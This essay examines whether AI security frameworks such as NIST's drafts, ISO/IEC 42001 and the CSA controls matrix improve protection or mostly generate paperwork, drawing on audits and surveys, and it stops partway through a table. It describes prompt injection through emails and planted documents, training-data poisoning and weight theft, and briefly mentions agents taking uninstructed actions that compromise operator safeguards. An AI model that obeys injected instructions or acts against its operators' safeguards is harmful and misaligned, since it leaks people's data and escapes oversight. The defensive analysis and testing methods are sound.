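# Do AI security frameworks protect systems or only produce compliance documents?

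## What AI security frameworks ask for and how protection would show

An AI security framework is a published set of aims, practices or requirements for protecting an AI system, its data, its model and the tools connected to it from theft, tampering, misuse and unauthorised access. Governments, standards bodies and industry associations issue them. A few are law, but most are voluntary, and an organisation can adopt a voluntary one simply by announcing that it follows it. It is fairly difficult to tell whether this makes the organisation harder to attack, because most of the available evidence, such as policies, survey answers and certificates, comes from the early stages of the process, before any effect on security would appear.

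### What an AI system adds to ordinary IT security

Ordinary IT security protects accounts, networks, software and stored data. Its staple measures are giving people only the access they need, installing updates, watching for unusual activity and keeping backups. These still apply to AI systems, which run on the same servers and networks. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes security guidance for federal agencies that many private firms also follow. Its *COSAiS Use Cases* describes the security of an AI system as "closely intertwined" with that of the infrastructure underneath it. AI also brings risks "distinct from traditional software", according to a NIST concept paper quoted in Campus Technology's *NIST Proposes New Cybersecurity Guidelines for AI Systems* (2025). These risks arise in the prompts, the training data, the model weights and the credentials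 that AI agents hold.

A prompt is the text a language model works from. It contains the user's question and often other text, such as the operator's standing instructions, passages from documents or the contents of an email. The model processes all of it as one stream and has no reliable way to separate the operator's instructions from instructions somebody has hidden in a document. In an attack that security researchers call prompt injection, an attacker can write "forward the last ten messages to this address" in an email and wait for an AI assistant to process it. A firewall is little help because the email looks like any other.

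Developers build a model from a collection of examples called training data. Someone who slips examples into the collection can change how the model behaves later, and this "poisoning" leaves no faulty line of code for an engineer to find and patch. Models also sometimes reproduce passages from their training data, so a firm that trains a model on private records may find those records in its answers. Training produces a set of weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that determine what the model does. A thief who copies the files containing the weights can run the model without the developer's filters and usage limits.

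The stakes are higher with AI agents because they take actions. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), a joint guide from NIST and two US security agencies, NSA and CISA, defines agents as AI systems that interact with an environment, receive information and autonomously execute actions in service of a goal. An agent typically consists of a generative model and software that gives it tools. To use those tools, it needs credentials, such as the passwords, keys or tokens that give access to a mailbox, a code repository or a payment system. An attacker who cannot steal these credentials can try to mislead the agent into misusing them.

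*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin et al., 2026), a draft NIST taxonomy, classifies attacks on AI by the type of learning method, the stage of the system's life at which they occur, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. When NIST (2026) announced the draft on November 9, it described the focus as attacks on agents, which the new edition indexes separately.

### Kinds of framework

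Two organisations that both follow an AI security framework may have promised very different things. The easiest way to sort frameworks is by what adopters have to do.

Risk-management guides leave the choice of measures largely to the adopter. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) deals with the responsible use of AI in general. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) explains that, for security, the AI RMF refers readers to other NIST documents, including the Cybersecurity Framework (CSF), a voluntary set of security outcomes for organisations of any type. NIST invites organisations to borrow "as many – or as few" suggestions from the AI RMF's companion playbook as suit them. The ten practices in the joint guide on agents are also voluntary, including the one to verify and strengthen containment before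 agents resume activity after an incident.

Certifiable management systems concern how an organisation runs itself. The best known for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard that requires an organisation to keep a written AI policy, assign responsibilities and have its leadership review the arrangements at planned intervals. An outside body can certify that the organisation does this. The certificate covers the management process, and the organisation largely decides which technical measures it needs to address its risks.

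Control catalogues list specific safeguards. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, publishes the AI Controls Matrix, which has 18 domains. Its *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) sets out one control that requires independent audit and assurance assessments at least once a year. NIST's catalogue, SP 800-53, covers IT systems in general, and NIST is now writing "overlays" that select and adapt its controls for AI. In an outline of the first overlay, NIST (2026) applies the least-privilege control, AC-06, to AI systems, which requires the organisation to authorise only the minimum access that users, services, models and data pipelines need for their assigned functions.

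Threat lists describe attacks but impose no duties. The Cloud Security Alliance recommends that companies draw on one of them, the LLM Top 10 from the software-security group OWASP, when they write policy. NIST's taxonomy serves a similar purpose. The overlay outline has a field in each control's entry for the number of the matching attack, so readers can see what the control is for.

Laws and contracts make requirements binding. The Cloud Security Alliance tells organisations to include the EU AI Act, among other regulations, in their audit plans. In the United States, procurement often makes voluntary frameworks mandatory for contractors, so the same controls can be optional for one firm and required for another. Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* notes that federal contractors must already implement SP 800-53 under acquisition rules and under FedRAMP, the government's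 authorisation programme for cloud services. It expects that SP 800-239, a newer NIST draft on AI data centres, may also become binding this way.

### Where NIST's drafts stood in December 2026

Two NIST projects would give US organisations a common text on AI security, and neither had produced a finished one by December 2026.

The Cyber AI Profile applies the CSF to AI. NIST published a concept paper in February 2025 and a preliminary draft by Megas and colleagues that December, with comments open until January 30, 2026. The draft has three focus areas. "Secure" covers protecting the AI systems that an organisation brings in, "Defend" covers using AI in its own cyber defence, and "Thwart" covers resilience against attackers who use AI. Only "Secure" is about AI security in the strict sense. NIST planned to follow the draft with an initial public draft during 2026, and held three working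 sessions on the text in April and May. In August the catalogue entry for Megas, Patrick and Snyder's *Workshop Summary Report for “Cyber AI Profile” Hybrid Workshop #1* (2026) still listed the profile as a draft. In mid-November the project page, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, gave its status as "Reviewing Comments".

The overlays are further behind. NIST first aimed for a public draft early in fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025. In January 2026 it issued an annotated outline, and only for predictive AI, meaning systems that forecast or classify, such as software that screens job applications. It set April to June 2026 as the new target for the first public drafts. On December 2, the January outline was still the newest overlay text on NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* page. The volumes on generative AI, AI developers and agents come later in the planned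 order. NIST intends to finish the series in 2027, "pending available resources".

In the outline, NIST also assumes that adopters already have a security programme and have implemented the "moderate" baseline of SP 800-53, a set of ordinary controls for systems whose compromise would do serious harm. It has asked reviewers for alternatives and says it will revisit the assumption. If an organisation's old systems cannot meet the baseline, an AI overlay would add controls while some of the ordinary ones beneath them were still missing.

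NIST has moved faster on agents and incidents. Version 1.0 of the joint key practices appeared on October 16, and comments on the taxonomy close on December 18. But an organisation that claims in December 2026 to follow NIST's profile for AI security is following a preliminary draft, and NIST has no overlay for chatbots.

These documents also use two names for the same technologies. On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which has federal agencies write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" without changing the range of technologies covered. Agencies can leave older documents as they are, according to the full text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. NIST changed the overlay project's abbreviation from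 COSAiS to COSIS on October 20, and the Cyber AI Profile is now the Cyber SI Profile, but the drafts keep their old titles. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* raises the possibility that federal terms will diverge from those in international standards and company compliance programmes.

### From adoption to outcome

The path from a framework to a prevented breach has four stages. Adoption is an organisation's decision to follow the framework, or its statement that it does. Implementation means that the framework's controls are in place in the relevant systems. Operating effectiveness means that the controls work as intended over time when somebody tests or attacks them. The outcome is the number, size and cost of breaches, and how fast staff contain them. NIST makes part of this distinction when it separates planning the implementation of controls from assessing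 their effectiveness.

An organisation can adopt a framework without applying its controls, or apply controls that fail under attack. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 organisations adopt a framework that calls for strict access limits. Seventy set the limits on their AI systems, and in fifty of those the limits withstand a competent tester. A survey of policies would count 100 organisations as protected, an inspection of settings would count 70, and testing would count 50. All three counts are accurate, but they measure different things. The number of breaches in the following year may not match any of them, because attackers choose their targets and some victims never notice. A year with few known breaches is therefore weak evidence that the controls work.

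When an employee asks an AI office assistant a question, for example, a search component finds relevant passages in an index of company files, the software adds them to the prompt, and a language model writes the answer. The security requirement is that the assistant reads only what that employee is allowed to read. A sales representative who asks about pay should get the general pay policy but no colleague's salary.

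The evidence that the company has adopted a framework is its security policy, which names the framework, lists the assistant as within scope and states the access rule. The policy is needed to establish what the assistant ought to do, but the company could have written it before buying the software, so it doesn't show that the assistant follows the rule.

Evidence of implementation would be a dated export of the live configuration, showing which permissions the search component uses. Engineers can let the component log in with a service account that reads every folder, and rely on a filter or a line in the prompt to hold back what the employee should not see. Or they can have it search with the employee's own permissions, so that forbidden files never reach the prompt. This second design comes much closer to least privilege in the sense of AC-06. A line in the prompt is a weak substitute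 because a planted document may override it.

The reviewer also needs to see the folder permissions, because the assistant inherits any mistakes in them. If someone opened the payroll folder to all staff years ago, an assistant that respects permissions perfectly will still show salaries to any employee who asks. If the company fine-tunes a model on its own files, meaning it trains the model further on them, their content is also stored in the model's weights, where folder permissions have no effect.

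Operating effectiveness has to be tested. A tester sets up a sales account and a payroll account and puts a file with an invented, recognisable figure in the payroll folder. She then uses the sales account to try to get the figure from the assistant by asking directly, rephrasing the question, and hiding an instruction in a document that sales staff can open. She also withdraws an employee's access to a folder and times how long the assistant keeps answering from it, because search indexes often update with a delay.

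A single refusal proves little because a model's output varies from run to run. If each attempt leaks with probability *p*, the chance that *n* independent attempts all stay clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, the highest leak rate compatible with *n* clean attempts at 95 per cent confidence. After a hundred clean attempts, the leak rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent, and the tester needs roughly 3,000 to lower that limit to 0.1 per cent. The limit applies only to attempts like the ones she made, and she has to repeat the test when the supplier updates the model or the company reorganises its files.

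An incident record shows the outcome, including who asked, which files the search component fetched, what the answer contained, when somebody noticed and when staff closed the gap. An empty incident register is reassuring only if the company logs these details and someone reads the logs. AI incident management is still immature. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announces a report on a May meeting of more than 400 participants and names monitoring and evidence collection as areas for further work. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, participants stressed that responders need visibility into deployed systems and access to useful evidence. If a company buys its assistant, the supplier holds some of that evidence.

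Two companies with identical leaks could also report different incident counts if they define incidents differently. NIST, NSA and CISA define a "control incident" as significant uninstructed action by an agent that compromises its operator's policies or safeguards. Actions directed by an adversary don't count as uninstructed, so if a planted document steers the assistant into leaking the payroll file, that is a security incident but not a control incident. NIST is considering a part of its general incident guidance on cybersecurity incidents involving AI, and possibly another on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions.

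### Self-assessment, audit, certification and testing

Evidence of the same kind is worth more or less depending on who gathers it and how. In a self-assessment the organisation judges itself. An audit brings in a person who is independent of the team that runs the system. In certification an outside body issues a certificate against a published standard, usually on the strength of an audit. Testing means trying to make the control fail. Applied to the office assistant, they look like this:

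| Check | What the checker does | Furthest link it normally reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | The IT manager answers "yes" to a question on whether access follows need | Adoption, or implementation if someone inspects the settings |
| Audit | An auditor reads the policy and samples configuration exports and access reviews | Implementation, or effectiveness if the auditor repeats the control's work |
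| Certification | A certifier confirms that the company has a functioning process for managing AI risks | Implementation of the management process |
| Testing | A tester tries to extract the planted payroll figure from a sales account | Operating effectiveness, for the methods tried and at that time |

In practice they overlap. The Cloud Security Alliance wants auditors to collect model documentation, training datasets, security configurations, inference logs (records of what the model received and produced) and output validation tests, which together touch every link. It also wants follow-up assessments after a fix, with red-teaming (simulated attacks) where appropriate, and records of results before and after. For the yearly assessment, it advises companies that only use someone else's AI to obtain the provider's audit report or certification, review it for gaps and raise concerns. Much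 of an AI customer's evidence therefore comes from its provider, and even a sound certificate may have no bearing on whether the customer left its own payroll folder open.

### Three views of what frameworks do

One view is that frameworks raise the minimum standard of security. Many organisations that deploy an AI assistant have no AI security specialist, and a catalogue gives them sensible measures they would not have drawn up themselves. Buyers can write these measures into contracts, as US agencies have done with SP 800-53, so that suppliers who would not have volunteered have to comply. NIST's decision to adapt familiar controls also makes starting easier for organisations that already use them. The argument depends on the controls staying in force after the contract is signed. If it is right, adopters should do better when tested than similar organisations that adopted nothing, and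 the weakest adopters should gain the most.

Critics reply that frameworks mostly yield paperwork. Adopters of a voluntary guide may follow as few of its suggestions as they like, so they can adopt it without changing anything. Even a demanding framework draws staff towards the items an assessor will look at, and compiling evidence takes time they could spend on permissions. Generative AI adds to this concern. MeriTalk's *NIST Drafts Guide for Using AI in Cyber Framework Assessments* describes a NIST draft of August 2026 with sample prompts for comparing a company's policies with the CSF, and for drafting a profile of its current security from documents and interview notes. NIST stresses that these examples are not assessment or assurance methods and that qualified staff should review the output. But when fluent documents take very little effort to produce, a buyer can infer less from receiving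 them. On this view, adoption could spread widely without any change in test results or breach rates.

Others defend the paperwork because they think a company cannot protect systems it has not listed. A company that does not know which drives its assistant indexes cannot check the permissions on them. The Cloud Security Alliance asks AI providers to keep evidence traceable between model versions, training data and deployed systems. If a dataset turns out to be poisoned, engineers can use that evidence to find the models to withdraw. Participants in NIST's workshop stressed that responders need to know in advance which vendor is responsible for what. These benefits depend on the list being accurate and on somebody using it. A register that staff complete for an auditor in March will not include a folder they connect in June. Comparing the register with a scan of what the assistant can reach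 would show how out of date it is.

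## What the framework texts specify and what they leave out

The text of a framework limits what an adopter can get from following it. If it does not cover who may read the files an AI office assistant draws on, a company can meet every requirement and still leak payroll data. Researchers look for such gaps by reading a framework and asking what could still go wrong in an organisation that followed it fully. This method requires no access to a company's systems and can identify frameworks that would fall short even if implemented perfectly, but it cannot show how adopters fare in practice.

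### A line-by-line audit of three AI frameworks

Madhavan, Yazdinejad and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities*, examined three texts in this way: NIST's AI RMF, the UK Information Commissioner's Office's AI and Data Protection Risk Toolkit, and the EU's Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI). The toolkit, from the UK's data protection regulator, is meant to help organisations limit the risks that AI poses to personal data. ALTAI is a checklist on matters such as human oversight, privacy and non-discrimination. None of the three is a security standard. Madhavan and colleagues object to organisations relying on them for security, but do not claim that they fail at their original purposes.

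For the audit, a "security concern" meant any recommendation or policy that could compromise security if an organisation implemented it as written. Five researchers from outside the author team read each text independently and logged each problem and the phrase that caused it. They then compared notes and discarded any concern they could not agree on. Their agreement, measured with Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.84 for the UK toolkit, 0.88 for the AI RMF and 0.90 for ALTAI. Alpha is 1 when coders agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more often than chance. These are good scores, but they only show that trained readers noticed the same phrases, some of which might cause no trouble in practice.

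Four outside experts then checked only a subset of the concerns, because the survey had to fit into 60 to 110 minutes. The subset was chosen semi-randomly, with the most serious concerns first. The experts judged whether an organisation that followed the text strictly, and did nothing else, would be vulnerable. A concern was kept if at least three of the four rated it confirmed or plausible. They rejected twelve, nine of them from the AI RMF, because they thought competent AI and security staff could handle those points safely.

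Madhavan and colleagues report 136 concerns and sort them by four root causes. Across their chapters, 60 concerns are under-defined processes, which lack the instructions an organisation needs to carry them out securely. An adopter of the AI RMF, for instance, has to decide when a system "exceeds risk tolerances". Another 33 are ambiguous specifications, such as the undefined phrase "acceptable limits". A further 31 are weaknesses that the researchers thought could expose sensitive data. The UK toolkit, for example, suggests mapping how data flows through a system but does not require it. The other 12 are controls that nobody could enforce as written, such as "regular tracking" with no frequency or method.

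Some of the 136 concerns have little to do with protecting a system from attack. One is about the UK toolkit's guidance that information be "easily accessible and easy to understand", and another is about ALTAI's lack of a consistent definition of fairness. Some of the incidents that Madhavan and colleagues use as illustrations, such as Amazon's biased recruiting tool and the UK's 2020 exam-grading algorithm, also went wrong without an attack. Others were intrusions, but the 2015 breach at the insurer Anthem happened almost eight years before NIST published the AI RMF, so it cannot show what following the AI RMF would have allowed or prevented.

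### What the gap percentage measures

The audit is best known for its percentages. Madhavan and colleagues write in the abstract that NIST's framework leaves 69.23% of identified risks unaddressed and that 80.00% of the UK toolkit's high-risk concerns remain unresolved.

The calculation starts from two ratings. The researchers gave each concern a likelihood from 1 (unlikely) to 5 (frequent) and a severity from 1 (negligible) to 4 (catastrophic), and multiplied them:

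risk score = likelihood × severity

The highest possible score is 20, and the averages were 10.54 for the AI RMF, 10.10 for the UK toolkit and 9.21 for ALTAI. Multiplying ranks like this is convenient but somewhat arbitrary, since a frequent event that does negligible harm scores 5 and an unlikely catastrophe scores 4. The researchers also used the two ratings to place each concern in one of four risk levels, with a matrix adapted from US Army practice. The Compliance-Security Gap Percentage (CSGP) comes from those levels:

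CSGP = (high and extremely high concerns ÷ all concerns) × 100

Every concern in this formula is a shortcoming that the researchers saw in the framework's text, and the percentage is the share of these that they considered serious. It doesn't measure how many risks the framework addresses, so 69.23% doesn't mean that NIST covers the other 31% of the risks an AI system faces. If the researchers had logged twenty more trivial complaints about the AI RMF, its percentage would have fallen without any change to the text. Cyber Science Lab nevertheless misreads the figure in *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities*, its web summary of the paper, writing that NIST "fails to address 69.23% of identified risks".

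The numbers also conflict with one another. A summary table in the paper lists 28 concerns for the AI RMF, 17 of them serious, and 78 for ALTAI, 49 of them serious. The chapters on the two texts have it the other way round, as does the table in the comparative section, and the root-cause counts add up to 78 for the AI RMF and 28 for ALTAI. The summary table has almost certainly swapped the two rows. With the rows corrected, the percentages are as follows:

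| Framework | All concerns | Extremely high | High | CSGP from these counts | Published CSGP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI RMF | 78 | 19 | 30 | 62.8% | 69.23% |
| ALTAI | 28 | 0 | 17 | 60.7% | 75.00% |
| UK toolkit | 30 | 3 | 16 | 63.3% | 80.00% |

The published percentages equal 54 of 78, 21 of 28 and 24 of 30. The totals are right, but each count of serious concerns is four or five higher than the chapters report. Two conflicting definitions may explain the difference. Under the formulas in the methods section, a likely event of moderate severity counts as high, but in the appendix's matrix it counts as medium. If five concerns in the AI RMF, four in ALTAI and five in the UK toolkit had that combination, counting them as high would give exactly the published percentages.

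The discussion section of *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* gives a third figure for the AI RMF, 56.41%, and root-cause scores of 8.50 and 5.79 on a measure that cannot exceed 1. The revised version that Madhavan and colleagues posted in July 2025 does not correct these inconsistencies.

On the corrected counts, the three frameworks are within three percentage points of each other. A single concern changes the result for ALTAI or the UK toolkit by more than that, so the corrected counts don't support the published ranking, in which NIST does best and the UK regulator worst.

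The audit's Root Cause Vulnerability Score is the share of a framework's total risk score that comes from one root cause. The shares add up to 1, so their average is always 1 divided by the number of root causes. The average is 0.33 for ALTAI, whose concerns fall under three causes, and 0.25 for the other two frameworks, whose concerns fall under four. Madhavan and colleagues present these averages as evidence about poorly defined processes, but the averages depend only on the number of root causes.

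The Attack Vector Potential Index multiplies each root cause's share of the concerns by its share of the risk and adds up the products. ALTAI has the highest value, 0.51, compared with 0.30 for the UK toolkit and 0.29 for the AI RMF. But summing the squares of each cause's share of the concerns gives the same three values to two decimals, without using any risk ratings. The index therefore measures how concentrated the concerns are under one root cause, as 19 of ALTAI's 28 are, and gives hardly any information about exposure to attackers.

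The list of phrases is more useful than the scores. An organisation that has adopted one of these texts could use the list to write its own answer to each open point, such as how often it will review an assistant's permissions.

### Gaps in older security standards

Madhavan and colleagues adapted their method from *Compliance Cautions* (Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues, 2020), which audited three US digital-security standards. Six researchers read the standards line by line, asking what could still go wrong in an organisation that complied perfectly, and found 148 issues of varying severity. Experts at partner organisations that used the standards assessed 49 of them. They recognised 36 in their own environments and thought another 10 could plausibly occur elsewhere. The experts assessed only a third of the issues, but their assessments are better evidence than a judgement on wording alone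 because they compared the text with systems they worked with.

These older texts were security standards with technical controls, and they were more detailed than the texts in the AI audit, but they still had gaps. The totals of 148 and 136 are not comparable because the texts and the readers differ. The compliance experts also confirmed that organisations commonly use such standards literally as checklists. Stevens and colleagues found no clearly defined process for reporting a flaw in a standard to the body responsible for it.

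Organisations do not rely on the text alone, however. In *Above and Beyond*, Stevens, Kokulu and colleagues (2022) studied providers of essential services such as electricity and healthcare, which must use compliance programmes and add their own measures where they see gaps. Madhavan and colleagues considered each framework in isolation and assumed flawless implementation, so their audit probably overstates the danger for an organisation that fills gaps, but it understates the danger for one that implements the text badly. The added measures also make it harder to attribute an adopter's success to the framework.

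### AI tools that nobody approved

A framework can also miss a risk altogether. Salahuddin, Rooney and Hasan (2026), in *AI Deployment and Cyber Governance Failures in Public-Sector Organizations*, listed ten causes of AI-related failures of cybersecurity governance in public bodies. They then checked five frameworks for provisions on each cause: the CSF, the AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001, the information-security standard ISO/IEC 27001, and COBIT, an IT governance framework from the professional association ISACA. They rated coverage as Full for explicit operational controls or accountability structures, Partial for general guidance that needs substantial adaptation, and None where they identified no relevant provision. Of the 50 ratings, 6 are Full, 23 Partial and 21 None.

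The row for "shadow AI", the use of AI tools by staff without the organisation's oversight, contains "None" five times. The only other row like this is for alert fatigue, where false alarms exhaust the security team. When a civil servant pastes a confidential draft into a consumer chatbot, the tool has not gone through procurement, so nobody has assessed the supplier or agreed terms for the data. The permissions on the official office assistant don't affect this leak. According to Salahuddin and colleagues, staff across Whitehall were already using generative AI tools widely when the UK Cabinet Office warned civil servants in 2023 not to enter sensitive data into them. Employee surveys suggest that such use is common elsewhere too.

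The ratings are fairly weak evidence. Salahuddin and colleagues describe them as analytical judgements, made without expert interviews or a formal coding process, and some contradict the paper's text. According to the abstract, no framework gives enough operational detail on shadow AI or "governance vacuum", meaning that no unit is accountable for what staff do with AI. The discussion of the table describes governance vacuum as "unaddressed" in all five frameworks, but the table rates all five as Partial. The AI RMF gets a Full on opaque AI decisions for its "Explain function", but the four functions the paper lists for it are Govern, Map, Measure and Manage.

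The shadow AI row is more convincing than the rest, though a defender of the frameworks could object that a general duty to keep an inventory of systems already covers chatbots. Salahuddin and colleagues reply that tools staff reach through consumer interfaces do not appear on standard asset registers. This seems right for any register built from purchases and installations, because an employee can use a chatbot in a browser without the company buying or installing anything. With a specific requirement, such as a list of approved AI services and a check of network traffic for others, the adopter would at least know where to look.

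### General wording and detailed controls

NIST and the other publishers can reasonably answer most of these criticisms. Their guides are general on purpose, because any fixed limit that suited a hospital, for example, could be wrong for a bank. They can also say that details belong in control catalogues, and the AI RMF refers readers elsewhere for security. If they are right, Madhavan and colleagues looked for controls in the wrong documents.

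The outside experts' rejection of nine NIST concerns lends this some support, since they expected competent staff to fill in what the text left open. But companies without an AI security specialist, which need guidance most, have nobody to do that. The referral also works only if a suitable catalogue exists, and NIST's AI overlays are unfinished. None of these studies compared organisations that followed a general text with similar ones that followed a detailed text, so how much harm the vagueness does in practice remains unknown.

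Detailed controls can also fail to prevent harm. One of the experts in the 2025 audit recommended encrypting stored files with AES-256 and data in transit with TLS 1.3, which an auditor can easily verify. An office assistant could meet both standards and still decrypt the payroll file and send a colleague's salary to the sales representative over an encrypted connection. Detail also goes out of date. Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025), in *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, catalogue 19 attacker objectives, 40 techniques and 112 subtechniques, but leave out the individual procedures that attackers follow because these are too numerous and change too quickly. Their catalogue is a vendor's, and only Cisco's framework earns a "Yes" on every dimension in their comparison with rivals, but they acknowledge this limit of their own work.

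How general a requirement is seems to matter less than whether two competent checkers would reach the same verdict on the same system. ALTAI's call for "state-of-the-art" data protection fails this test. The least-privilege control AC-06 names no folder or product, but once the company has written down who needs which files, a tester with a sales account can check whether the assistant follows that list. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, calls for standards that are "adoptable, measurable, and technically grounded". A general framework could come close to this by requiring each adopter to set and record its own thresholds. For "regular tracking", the company would have to choose an interval, and an auditor could check whether the company kept to it. Without such a requirement, a company that tracks once in five years can claim to follow the text.

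Vague wording matters more when the law rewards adoption. In *NIST's Software UnStandards*, Choi (2025) describes Ohio's 2018 Data Protection Act, which shields businesses from liability for data breaches if they implement appropriate controls such as NIST's CSF. In a lawsuit under the act, a court may have to decide whether a company that lost its customers' data had implemented the CSF. The company has a strong incentive to interpret the framework's outcomes generously, and the framework may not set a fixed threshold that the customers can show the company missed.

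## What organisations report and what scans of their systems show

Researchers can learn what adopters do only by surveying them or inspecting their systems, and most published figures on AI security come from surveys. The results vary widely. One recent survey found that 24% of organisations had security practices for AI, and another found that 64% had a process for assessing it. Much of the difference comes from who answered and what counted as a yes.

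### A random sample of UK businesses

The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and the Home Office, which sell no security products, commission a yearly survey of cyber security. For DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), Ipsos questioned a random sample of 2,112 businesses between August and December 2025, mostly by telephone. DSIT weighted the answers to represent UK businesses of all sizes, except sole traders. According to DSIT, the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Compliance review of statistics from the Cyber Security Breaches Survey* (2026) found the statistics clear and insightful.

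This edition was the first to include questions about AI. About 31% of businesses were using AI, introducing it or actively considering it. Of these, 24% said they had cyber security practices or processes to manage the risks of AI, 38% planned to introduce them within 12 months, and 31% had no such plans.

The 24% figure is slightly lower than the share of AI users that take precautions, because businesses that are only considering AI have little to secure yet. Only 21% of all businesses had already adopted AI tools, and about 7% (24% of 31%) had AI security practices. Even if all of that 7% were already using AI, they would be only about a third of the businesses that do. Allowing for sampling error, the share could be as high as around two-fifths, so more than half of the UK businesses using AI still reported no security practice for it.

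It is less clear what the 24% had in place. DSIT asked whether organisations had specific practices for AI risks, and a manager could reasonably say yes after only telling staff not to paste customer data into a chatbot. Ipsos spoke to the person most responsible for cyber security. In businesses with fewer than ten employees, which make up 81% of UK employers, only 3% of these people worked in IT. DSIT also warns that organisations may give answers that make them look good. The share with controls that would withstand a test is therefore probably lower than 24%.

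A second official survey, the UK government's *UK business data survey 2026*, found that AI policies were more common. Only 17% of businesses using AI had no policy on it, and 56% of large businesses had a formal written one. Both surveys could be right if many firms have a rule about using AI but no security measures to back it up. The surveys also cover different firms, so a percentage "of businesses using AI" refers to a different group in each. The second survey found that 41% of businesses that handle digitised data used AI, twice the share DSIT found among all businesses. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) put AI use in June 2026 at 28% of businesses with fewer than ten employees and about 35% of larger ones.

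### Businesses with controls but no certificate

DSIT's survey also covers both certificates and controls for ordinary IT, so the two can be compared, which AI surveys rarely allow. Cyber Essentials is a UK government-backed scheme that certifies basic controls in five areas: firewalls, secure configuration, user access, malware protection and software updates. DSIT found that 24% of businesses reported controls in all five areas, but only 5% said they adhered to the scheme. Among large businesses the figures were 70% and 35%.

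These controls are self-reported too, and some of the questions are about documents. For instance, DSIT asked businesses whether they had a policy to install security updates within 14 days, and 34% said they did. A company with such a policy and nobody to carry it out would also have said yes. Audits can have the same weakness. Of the 18% of businesses that had carried out a cyber security vulnerability audit in the past year, 77% had used it to check whether they had a cyber security strategy.

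In the 44 follow-up interviews, some organisations explained why they wanted certificates. A small technology firm was looking into Cyber Essentials "purely because clients are asking for it". A charity was considering Cyber Essentials Plus, which includes an external technical assessment, as "a means to an end" because it helps with insurance. Critics of frameworks would call this symbolic adoption, which means adopting a framework for its outward value without changing daily practice. But one medium-sized business said that working towards Cyber Essentials Plus had helped it find gaps it might otherwise have missed.

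### Executives and breached companies

The higher figure comes from the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026*, which asked whether organisations had "a process in place to assess the security of AI tools" before deploying them. In 2026, 64% of respondents said yes, up from 37% a year earlier. The 64% comprises 40% whose organisations review their tools periodically and 24% whose organisations assess them only once. A single assessment may soon be out of date because suppliers update their models.

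According to AB magazine's *Companies strengthen cyber defences*, the 804 respondents came from 92 countries and included senior executives, academics, members of civil society and public-sector cybersecurity leaders. Many of them probably work for far larger organisations than the typical business in DSIT's sample. The World Economic Forum counts any employer with up to 1,000 staff as small, while DSIT's "small" businesses have 10 to 49. A company can also truthfully report a process for assessing AI tools if it only sends each AI supplier a security questionnaire and files the reply, whatever the reply contains.

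The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, interviews organisations that have suffered a data breach for a yearly study sponsored by IBM. The 2026 edition covers 602 organisations. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) reports that only 40% of them used access controls on AI models and data. About one in five had suffered an attack on an AI model or application, and 92% of those lacked proper AI access controls. The previous year's figures were 13% for AI breaches and 97% for missing controls (IBM, 2025).

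The 92% means little on its own, since many organisations with no AI incident also lacked access controls, but the published figures allow a rough comparison. *Policy without control* (Emerging Europe, 2026), a detailed reading of the report, gives the exact share with an AI incident as 21%, or about 126 organisations. About 116 of these lacked proper access controls and ten had them. In the whole sample, about 361 organisations lacked access controls on AI and 241 had them. If the two questions measured the same thing, 32% of organisations without controls had an AI incident (116 of 361), compared with 4% of those with controls (10 of 241).

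This is the strongest evidence in any of these surveys that a specific AI control goes together with fewer AI incidents, but it is much weaker than it first appears. The 92% refers to "proper" controls, and staff who have just dealt with an AI breach are likely to conclude that their controls were not proper. The 40% refers to any access controls on AI. Organisations with good access controls may also be better at everything else. But some of the organisations without controls may have had hardly any AI to attack, which would make the real difference larger. Because every organisation in the sample had suffered some kind of breach, the figures also don't show how controls affect the chance of avoiding one.

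In the same study, 32% of the organisations had an AI governance policy in 2026, 33% were still writing one and 35% had none. The share without a finished policy was therefore 68%, up from 63% in IBM's *2025 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2025). Emerging Europe reports that five of the six governance measures that can be compared became less common. Strict approval of AI deployments fell from 45% to 38%, the use of governance frameworks from 39% to 33%, and regular audits for unapproved AI from 34% to 29%. Only adversarial testing rose, from 22% to 25%.

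These declines don't show that companies abandoned their safeguards, because Ponemon studies a different set of organisations each year. It chooses them by judgement, so nobody can calculate a margin of error. It thinks its selection favours organisations with more mature security programmes. IBM, which analyses and publishes the results, sells identity and encryption products of the kind the report presents favourably. All the figures on policies and governance come from staff describing their own employer.

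### Polls from security firms and a professional body

Many of the other figures from 2026 come from organisations with something to sell. TechInformed reports on a Cybersecurity Insiders survey published by Check Point, a security company. ISACA, the professional association behind the COBIT framework, ran its own poll, and it sells training and professional certificates. A director at Pentera, which sells automated security testing, wrote The Hacker News article about the company's survey of US security chiefs. The New Indian Express covers a report from Sprinto, which sells compliance software. Supply & Demand Chain Executive's *AI Governance vs. AI Control* summarises scores from CYE, a company that assesses cyber risk.

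| Source of the figures | Respondents | Policy and governance | Controls and practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check Point | 1,042 cybersecurity and IT professionals | 45% have documented AI security policies | 14% actively enforce and audit them |
| ISACA | Number not published in its article | 38% have a formal, comprehensive AI policy | 12% have a documented, regularly tested process for shutting down or overriding AI |
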